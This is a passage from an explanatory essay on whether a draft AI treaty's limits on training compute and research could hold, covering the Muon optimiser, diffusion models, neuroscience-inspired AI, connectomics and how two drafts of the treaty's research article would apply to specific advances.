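The textbook step was too slow for training. It raises a singular value of 0.01 to only 0.076 in five steps. Jordan's team added a fifth-power term and tuned the coefficients so that small values grow faster:

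$$s \leftarrow 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

Now 0.01 becomes 0.034, then 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. The values end up between about 0.7 and 1.2 and never settle at exactly 1, but this is close enough for training. The steps also work in 16-bit arithmetic, which GPUs do quickly.

Muon adds little arithmetic to training. Each step of its iteration takes three matrix multiplications, so five steps on an n × n matrix take about 30n³ operations. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B operations, so Muon increases the total by a fraction of about 5n/B. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and a batch of four million tokens, that is about 1%.

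Jordan first tested Muon in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, where it improved the speed record by 35%. Each run took less than half an hour and so used at most 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/700 of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted Muon to larger models by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by making the size of updates consistent across matrices of different shapes. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the training compute.

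Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, three times the MIRI limit. At that scale some attention scores grew out of control, so Moonshot had to add a further correction that shrinks the query and key matrices when this happens. Another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, used Muon for GLM-4.5. Leading American companies seldom disclose their optimisers, so outsiders can't tell how widely frontier developers use Muon.

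Researchers dispute the size of the saving. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), argued that many comparisons overstate the gains from new optimisers because researchers tune the old ones less carefully. When they tuned every optimiser thoroughly, the best Muon-type optimisers were 1.4 times faster than AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. By Moonshot's figure, a run with such an optimiser at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would match an AdamW run of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. By the Stanford figure for larger models, it would match one of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the smaller gain would save a great deal of money on a large training run, but on its own it would do little to weaken a limit.

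### From thermodynamics to image generators

A drop of ink in still water loses its shape and spreads until the water is evenly coloured, because its molecules move at random. Non-equilibrium thermodynamics studies systems that are changing in this way. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published one of its central results, which relates the work done in many rapid, irreversible changes to a property of the system at rest.

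Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley applied these ideas to machine learning in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They treated a picture like the drop of ink. Their method adds a little random noise to it many times over, until only noise remains, and trains a neural network to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from fresh noise and works backwards. One noising step is

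$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where x is the list of pixel values, ε is random noise from a bell curve, and β is a small number that sets how much noise to add. The method depends on a mathematical property of diffusion. If every step is small enough, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, so the network has to learn only the curve's centre and width. Reversing all the noise in one jump would be far harder, because a field of pure noise could have come from any picture at all.

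The 2015 paper showed that this worked on handwritten digits, textures and small photographs, but it attracted little attention for several years. Most researchers in image generation preferred generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford arrived at a similar method from statistics. They used score matching, a technique from 2005, to train a network to predict which small changes would make a noisy picture more probable.

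In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley showed that the two approaches were closely related, and made diffusion competitive. They trained the network to predict the noise in a picture, using a version of the U-Net, a network design from medical image analysis. β rose from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, which leaves about 0.6% of the original signal. On a standard set of small photographs, they got a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17, better than most GANs. This score compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

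But each picture required 1,000 passes through the network. Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Ermon noted later in 2020 that making 50,000 tiny pictures this way took about 20 hours on one graphics card, while a GAN needed less than a minute. Their method skipped most of the passes and ran 10 to 50 times faster. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI improved the network and used a second model to steer pictures towards a chosen category. Their system scored 2.97 on a harder set of photographs, compared with 6.02 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN.

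Robin Rombach and colleagues in Munich and Heidelberg then reduced the method's computation enough for wide use by compressing each picture with a separate network and running the diffusion on the compressed version. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, this reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, uses this approach. Its developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips, which comes to at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the limit in the MIRI draft.

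The gain from diffusion is hard to express as a saving in compute, because no GAN of the time could draw such varied scenes from a written description, however much compute it used. It is also unclear how much credit thermodynamics deserves. Yang Song and Ermon started from statistics, and researchers can now derive diffusion models without mentioning physics. Without the 2015 paper, image generators might have come a year or two later. But Yang Song and Ermon's method also drew on physics, since it generated pictures with Langevin dynamics, a procedure named after a physicist who described particles jostling in a fluid in 1908.

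Diffusion is also used for much more than pictures. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, uses it to predict the positions of atoms in proteins and drugs, and Google DeepMind's GenCast uses it to forecast the weather. Most language models still don't use it and write one token at a time. A ban on diffusion research in 2015 would therefore have deprived medicine and weather forecasting of a useful tool, and done much less to slow the language models that supporters of a halt now worry about.

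### What a reviewer could have foreseen

A reviewer looking for mathematics that might speed up AI would probably have started with fast matrix multiplication, because its connection to neural networks is obvious and a lower exponent sounds like a direct saving in computation. The reviewer would have had no reason to single out Schulz's iteration. A rule based on subject matter would therefore have covered fast matrix multiplication but missed Schulz's iteration, which by 2024 had been in print for 91 years.

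Muon itself was easier to recognise as AI research, since its stated purpose was to train neural networks. A rule could cover that adaptation step without restricting numerical linear algebra, but it would be hard to enforce because the invention takes a few lines of code and a test takes half an hour on eight chips. Diffusion was also recognisable early, because Sohl-Dickstein's team presented it at a machine-learning conference. But a reviewer in 2015 would have had little reason to rank it above the many other methods for generating images, most of which proved unimportant.

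The people who release a result may not know everything that is in it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found another major result in the paper on the 9/4 exponent. An intermediate step shows that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list, the kind of bound researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir does not know whether anyone there had noticed it.

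AI systems now produce much of the new mathematics, which leaves less time for review. For its October release, OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 722 manuscripts. According to Mowshowitz, solutions took about three hours of computing on average. Harvey, a specialist in fast multiplication, concludes that such a system already solves hard problems far better than any human. A reviewer who spent one working day on each manuscript would need almost three years.

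## Cognitive neuroscience and maps of the brain

AI has always been closer to the study of the brain than to most of mathematics or physics. Artificial neural networks take their name and their basic unit from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Since then, AI researchers have borrowed several ideas about how brains or animals work and rebuilt them in software. Some now hope to copy the brain's structure from a map of its wiring. That work has produced good models of parts of a fly's brain but no useful AI so far.

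### Convolution

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the animals patterns of light. Some cells fired only for a bar or edge at a particular angle in one place. Others also responded best to one angle, but did so anywhere within a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested in 1962 that cells of the second kind collect signals from many cells of the first kind.

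Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this arrangement into a neural network in 1980. One layer of Fukushima's neocognitron searched for the same small patterns at every position in an image. The next layer responded if a pattern turned up anywhere nearby, and further pairs of layers combined simple patterns into complicated ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, to read handwritten postcodes. The search for a pattern is an operation called convolution:

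$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} w_{a,b}\;x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here x is the image, y is how strongly the pattern appears at each position, and w is a small grid of parameters, the same at every position. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to an output layer of the same size would take 100 million parameters, while a 5 × 5 pattern takes 25. The network also needs fewer examples, because what it learns from one part of an image applies to the rest.

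AlexNet was a convolutional network, as were nearly all the leading image-recognition systems for most of the next decade. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer could match them with almost none of the convolutional structure built in. It needed about 300 million training pictures to do so, and did worse than convolutional networks when it had only the 1.3 million in the usual collection. The idea from the cat's brain had reduced the amount of data needed, so it mattered less once developers had plenty. A reviewer in 1962 would have had little reason to connect the original study of cat vision with AI.

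### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning came more from psychology than from neuroscience. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns in proportion to the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Their equation treated each trial as a single event, so it could not describe how expectations change from moment to moment. Arthur Samuel at IBM had written a program for draughts that adjusted its rating of a position towards its rating of the positions that followed. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology before computer science, and Andrew Barto combined these ideas, and Sutton published the general method in 1988.

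The method keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect in each situation s. After moving to the next situation s′ and receiving a reward r, the program updates the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. α sets how fast the program learns, and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. The program compares each prediction with the next, so it can learn at every step without waiting for the final outcome.

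Suppose an animal hears a tone at an unpredictable moment, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light appears with that value, which makes an error of 0.5 at the light and raises the value of the tone to 0.25. The errors develop like this:

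| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The prediction error moves earlier until nearly all of it occurs at the tone. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the moment it was expected is close to −1.

Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist then in Switzerland, had been recording from the neurons that release dopamine in monkeys' brains. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead of at the juice itself, and they paused if the juice did not come when it was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in Sutton's equation behaves the same way, so a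 theory from psychology and computing explained the recordings.

In a more recent example, DeepMind researchers improved reinforcement learning in 2017 by making a program predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for the same kind of prediction in mice, and reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons predict larger rewards than others. The improved algorithm did not depend on the mouse recordings.

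### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from screen pixels. It used a convolutional network, temporal-difference errors and a technique called experience replay. Consecutive moments of a game look almost the same, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on small random samples. When the team switched replay off, DQN's score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

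The DQN paper linked replay to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found that groups of hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored also fired together while it slept. According to a theory published the next year, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and replays them among older ones, so that the cortex can learn slowly without forgetting. But AI researchers already had the method. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published experience replay for AI in 1992, to get more use out of experience that is hard to collect. Neuroscience may still have given DeepMind a reason to take the method seriously.

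### How much neuroscience contributes now

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues, makes the best-known case for using neuroscience in AI research. It argues that the brain can suggest new algorithms and can also support existing ones, because a method the brain is known to use is probably worth pursuing. *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by Anthony Zador and colleagues including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, argues that AI lacks abilities that people share with other animals, above all acting in the physical world. It proposes comparing artificial animals with real ones, for example by testing whether an artificial beaver can build a dam.

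The largest advances since about 2017 give this case little support. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, justified the design by its translation quality and faster training on parallel chips, without appealing to the brain. Faster attention software, Muon and larger training runs also came from engineering and mathematics. Zador's argument is still most plausible for robots.

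Citations show the same pattern. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Morgan Frank and colleagues traced references between fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI papers cited philosophy and other distant subjects heavily, while modern ones mostly cite computer science and mathematics. Ideas also seem to spread poorly from AI to neuroscience, where citations to AI-related papers have spread only to a limited extent, according to *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025).

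However, a commentary listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argues that reference lists may understate neuroscience's influence on AI, and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis wrote a doctoral thesis on memory and the hippocampus, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, first studied experimental psychology. A reviewer could not have predicted AlexNet from Hinton's degree, but restrictions on either field would still affect people who later work in the other.

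### A brain-inspired model taken apart

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, describes a small network of 27 million parameters that let researchers test how much a brain-inspired design contributes. The network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the way different parts of the brain work at different speeds. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model had trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no internet text.

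ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* and confirmed that it was unusually good for its size. It scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then removed or replaced one part at a time, a method called ablation. When they replaced only the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original, although nobody had tuned the replacement.

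Most of the performance came instead from revising answers repeatedly and from training on the example grids of the puzzles the model would be tested on. The model feeds its draft answer back into itself for each revision. A version trained with a single pass got about half the score of one trained with eight, and the first revision alone added 13 points. When the testers removed all the other puzzles from its training, the model still scored 31%. It identifies each puzzle by a code it learned in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on.

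Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model then simplified the design by replacing the two modules with one network of about 7 million parameters. ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on the first set of puzzles and 8% on the second. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) showed that the system benefits from solving many altered copies of a puzzle and taking a majority vote, so part of its score comes from brute force rather than reasoning. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes much of Sapient's result to repeated revision and little to hierarchy. The March 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* includes a still smaller system, with 76,000 parameters, that scored 20 to 34% by searching for the shortest description of each puzzle, an idea from information theory.

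Sapient's interest in the brain led to a useful model, but a reviewer who restricted that model for being brain-inspired would have focused on the wrong part of it. Looping a network's output back into itself was already a known engineering technique, and the simplified versions no longer rely on the comparison with the brain.

### The hope of a cheaper learning method

Investors still fund AI research inspired by the brain. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power, and says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. It hopes to find what Chowdhry's *Flourish* calls the brain's "core algorithm", and to build AI that doesn't need today's huge amounts of computing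 and data.

The argument for such an algorithm starts from how little data people need in order to learn. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. Kimi K2 trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. The genome does not explain the difference in any simple way, because it holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or more connections. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from learning.

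In a 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match what a human brain does, although figures a hundred times higher or lower are also plausible. A single H100 runs at about this speed, which over 18 years adds up to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little more than half the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. If people learned how the brain does this and could reproduce it on a chip, such a cap on training compute would allow AI of roughly human ability.

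The comparison leaves out a lot. Evolution tuned the brain's starting state over hundreds of millions of years, and even a short genome can encode very good biases about what to learn. Children also see, touch and experiment, so language is only part of their data. But blind children learn to speak fluently, which suggests that sight explains only some of the gap. And a language model learns far more facts than any person, so its task is different. A more efficient method is still possible, but the comparison doesn't show that it is simple, or that neuroscientists will find it before AI researchers develop something as good on their own.

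### What the maps contain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, finished in 1986, to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Much of that drop came from AI taking over the tracing.

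They distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the real brain. The table shows the main maps and models of recent years:

| Animal | Size | What researchers got from it |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 neurons | Simulated worms that reproduce a few basic behaviours |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million connections | A model that predicts which neurons respond to taste and touch during feeding and grooming |
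| Male fruit fly, 2026 | Over 166,000 neurons, about 125 million connections | A map of the brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse, part of the visual cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million connections | A map matched to recordings of activity in the same tissue |
| Mouse, whole cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million simulated neurons, 26 billion connections | A simulation with partly inferred wiring, for studying disease |
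| Human, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | About 16,000 neurons, 104 of them fully checked | A map of less than a millionth of the brain |

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male fly map the largest brain map to date, and IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives the map's size. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes the whole-cortex simulation, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

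The 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues shows how much wiring alone can explain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total, which slowly decays, crosses a threshold. The map supplies the connections, and a separate prediction of each neuron's chemistry determines whether it excites or quiets its neighbours. When the team switched on the sugar-tasting neurons in the model, the right feeding neurons responded. Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled the fly's motion vision. The map does not give the strength of every connection, so they trained the model on a visual task to find the missing values. The trained model matched recordings from dozens of experiments.

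In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected these models to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds at a time and then passes on the activity of a few chosen neurons as commands such as "turn" or "groom". A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry such commands. Separate software, trained in advance to imitate flies, moves the legs. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed on sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model, and the video of the simulated fly would look much the same.

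Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by attaching a roundworm's connectome to the fly's body and training the links between them by reinforcement learning (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). The fly walked because the training had made the wrong animal's connectome usable, so walking is no evidence that a model has captured how a fly's brain works. A fair test would compare the real connectome with a random network, but Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to do that.

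No model yet meets the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for even a minimal emulation. Brain maps lack most of the chemistry that changes how neurons behave, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings in mice cover about a million cells, or 1% of the brain. The Decoder reports that Eon still plans to emulate a 70-million-neuron mouse brain within two years.

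Mapping a mouse connectome may soon be affordable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected it to take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. The estimate is lower because of tissue that swells to make neurons easier to see, coloured labels that tell them apart, and better tracing software.

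A limit on chips would do little to prevent anyone from running a simulated mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulation with simplified neurons takes around 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of what one H100 can do, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes in total, which is within that range. A lack of data about the mouse would constrain the simulation long before the legal limit on computing power did.

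### Would a wiring map reveal the learning method?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his theory, the learning subsystem starts out knowing little and acquires knowledge and skills during life. The steering subsystem contains innate drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company, and so determines what the learning subsystem is rewarded for. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, summarises the theory for general readers.

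Byrnes (2023) explains in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that the learning and steering subsystems carry different risks. Someone who understood the learning subsystem could build a very capable AI, but if nobody had yet worked out the steering subsystem's drives, they might want to make the AI compassionate and have no idea how. Byrnes would therefore like neuroscientists to study the steering subsystem first and the learning algorithm much later, but thinks nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms are doing the opposite.

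Byrnes expects more connectomes to help mainly with understanding the drives. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. In AI terms, it shows the trained parameters and gives only indirect evidence of the procedure that set them. The cortex also repeats a similar pattern throughout, which many small laboratories have already studied, so mapping all of it would add little. The steering subsystem consists of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own wiring and job. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that pace the work would take centuries. A full map would show them which groups to study first. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, makes a similar case to policymakers. It notes that current maps of mammalian brains omit the deep structures behind reward and social behaviour, and that these structures might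 suggest better goals to give an AI.

The roundworm supports Byrnes's doubts about wiring. Researchers have had its connectome since 1986 and still cannot fully emulate its 302 neurons. A commenter on an essay about brain emulation raised a similar comparison with language models. Developers can read every parameter and signal inside these models, which is a far better record than any connectome, but they have not derived a general theory of intelligence from it.

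That essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that nobody may need such a theory. A project could emulate pieces of a brain long before it could emulate a whole person, and AI companies are better placed than anyone to use those pieces. They could make a model of mouse cortex many times larger and train it as they train other networks. Projects would probably also use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, which would make the result more capable without making it more human. The research would therefore become dangerous well before it produced its benefit, a trustworthy digital person. The essay concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress.

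In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes agreed that a project to emulate a whole human brain would be harmful, but defended connectomics. Byrnes argued that copying a brain without understanding it would be hopelessly slow, because even the fastest computers cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 arcade game Pong in real time. Byrnes also argued that the danger lies in learning how an animal works out something new, whereas a snapshot of its cortex would at best reveal what it knows, and AI already has plenty of knowledge.

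The essay's author was less sure about connectomics than about emulation as a whole, and had two main objections. The first was that AI safety researchers have often accepted a small increase in AI capabilities in exchange for a large gain in safety, and the gain has seldom come. The second was that research on drives may be safe only because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, in which case it would not solve the safety problem either. Byrnes answered that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal more closely, and that work on drives will not happen by itself, since companies can build powerful AI without it. Much of the disagreement is about strategy. The author mainly wants to delay advanced AI, and so sees almost any progress on brain algorithms as a loss. Byrnes does not expect a worldwide halt to basic AI research and wants safety research to be ready.

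Others think both of them overrate emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI, and that most of their value depends on a global AI moratorium giving the technology time to mature. But a moratorium would also strengthen the essay's argument, because emulation research would then be a way to discover the AI algorithms that the ban was meant to block.

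Byrnes's distinction is the most precise line anyone has proposed within neuroscience, but it would be hard to apply. The theory behind it is one researcher's synthesis, and other neuroscientists may divide the brain differently. A whole-brain map includes the cortex even if its makers want to study drives. A rule against connectomics in general, which Scher and colleagues mention along with brain-inspired AI, would stop the work Byrnes considers most useful for safety. Stated aims are also a poor guide. Byrnes observes that many people developing new kinds of AI sincerely describe their work as safety research. Flourish is an easier case because it says openly that it wants the brain's algorithm in order to build AI. But if a university laboratory collected the same data to study epilepsy, Flourish could download it.

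### What medicine has at stake

The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that 3.4 billion people, 43% of the world's population, had a nervous system condition in 2021. Basic brain research has helped such patients in ways the researchers did not plan. Hubel and Wiesel later showed that a kitten with one eye covered in early life permanently loses most of the sight in that eye. Doctors now operate much earlier on babies born with cataracts, partly because of this finding. The prediction-error theory of dopamine is now a standard starting point for addiction research.

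Connectomes may help with diseases that leave no visible damage. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to find subtle "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric disease in the wiring. Researchers can use the simulated mouse cortex to follow a seizure as it spreads, or to try many ideas about Alzheimer's disease before testing any of them on living tissue. These benefits have yet to be realized, and a simulation that omits most of the brain's chemistry will predict the effects of many drugs poorly. But fly laboratories already use connectomes every day.

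If a government adopted Byrnes's distinction and restricted only research on the learning subsystem, some of this work could continue, such as studies of hunger circuits in the hypothalamus, which matter for obesity. But Alzheimer's disease does its early damage in and around the hippocampus, many seizures begin in the cortex, and Parkinson's disease destroys the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine. These regions are all part of the learning subsystem, and researchers who study how they fail also have to study how they learn.

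## A draft treaty that restricts research

A government that wanted to allow studies of hunger but stop studies of how the cortex learns would have to define the difference in words that officials in other countries would read the same way. MIRI has tried to write such a definition for AI research as a whole in its draft treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Article VIII lists the research that governments would monitor or forbid, and Article IX describes how they would check that other countries complied.

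MIRI has published two versions of the draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues revised the text for a November 2025 paper and made the research limits narrower, at least in wording.

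### Two wordings

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* lists five kinds of restricted research. The November draft has four, plus an exemption:

| Subject | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement that makes frontier models more capable, or makes AI development, deployment or use more efficient | Improvements that "significantly" raise general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computing resources it needs |
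| Distributed training | All methods, and any training method suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that help developers evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Manufacturing AI-relevant chips | All advances | All advances |
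| Designing AI chips | Faster or more efficient designs | Faster or more efficient designs |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in this article | Exempt if the work does not advance general abilities |

The November draft does not define "significantly", "dramatically" or "materially", so it is unclear whether it covers Muon, the optimiser based on a 1933 matrix routine. Moonshot found that Muon roughly halved the compute needed for training, while the Stanford team found a saving of only about a tenth in its larger models. The book draft covers Muon whichever figure is right. Under the November draft, a reviewer would have to choose between the two studies and then decide whether halving the compute is dramatic.

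Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. Methods improve steadily, by about a factor of three a year. They also occasionally improve suddenly, as with the transformer, and these jumps may come with little warning. And another approach to AI might succeed with far less compute than neural networks need. The November wording covers sudden jumps better than steady improvement. Four innovations that each cut the compute needed by a quarter would, if their savings multiplied, give slightly more than a threefold gain, though few people would call any of them dramatic. But the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If future progress is equally concentrated, a rule against large improvements could stop most of it.

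The commentary printed with the November article is much broader than the article. It calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including work on better inference algorithms. An official who used the commentary to interpret the article would arrive at a rule close to the book's wording.

### Five advances under each draft

Nobody has applied either draft to a real case. On a plain reading, they would treat five of the advances from earlier sections like this:

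| Advance | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturing process for both phone and AI chips | Restricted | Restricted |
| FlashAttention | Restricted | Depends on how a reviewer measures the saving |
| Federated learning for phone keyboards | Restricted | Allowed, unless a reviewer foresees its use in large training runs |
| The proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | Allowed | Allowed |
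| A connectome | Allowed as biology, restricted as a way to build AI | Allowed for now |

Neither draft exempts chip processes that are used first in phones. Both would have restricted the research behind TSMC's 7-nanometre process, for example, because it was plainly relevant to AI chips. The commentary in the November draft gives a narrower reason for the clause. Governments can track AI chips because so few factories can make them, so the treaty has to prevent new ways of making untracked chips. That is a good reason to restrict a cheap process that small factories could run, but a weaker one to restrict a finer process at TSMC, where inspectors would already be counting the chips.

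A finer chipmaking process would also make data centres easier to hide, but restricting research on it would deny phones and scientific computers the same improvement. Scher and colleagues hope that the research limits will have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which seems unlikely if governments enforce this clause as written.

The book draft covers FlashAttention because it makes AI development more efficient. For the same reason, it covers the work of Nvidia's coding agent, which beat the company's own attention software by as little as 0.4%. The November draft covers dramatic cuts in "computational resources", which could mean either FLOP or time on a chip. FlashAttention saves time but no FLOP. Even if a reviewer thought its 1.7-fold speedup over Nvidia's well-tuned training software was too small, they could still restrict it for making longer inputs practical, if that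 counts as a significant gain in capability.

Even the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would probably not restrict PagedAttention and speculative decoding. Its Article II defines the methods used to create frontier models and excludes any method that does not change a trained model's parameters. Both techniques change only how a finished model runs. This exclusion fits poorly with Article VIII, which mentions efficiency in the "deployment, or use" of AI. A strict reviewer could also point out that faster generation speeds up reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters.

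The drafts differ most clearly on federated learning. The book draft restricts it twice, as distributed training and as a training method for consumer hardware, even if the model only predicts the next word on a phone. Under the November draft, a reviewer would ask whether the method could enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities. In 2016 the answer would almost certainly have been no. The method would therefore have been public for seven years by the time Google DeepMind adapted it into DiLoCo, which a reviewer could reasonably restrict.

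MIRI has since found more reason to worry about such methods. Its *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes Robi Rahman's simulation of training across many sites, each too small to require monitoring. In the simulation, a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. No published run over the internet has come close. But if the simulation is right, the chip limit alone would not stop a rich and determined developer, and the case for restricting DiLoCo is stronger than it appears from today's volunteer networks.

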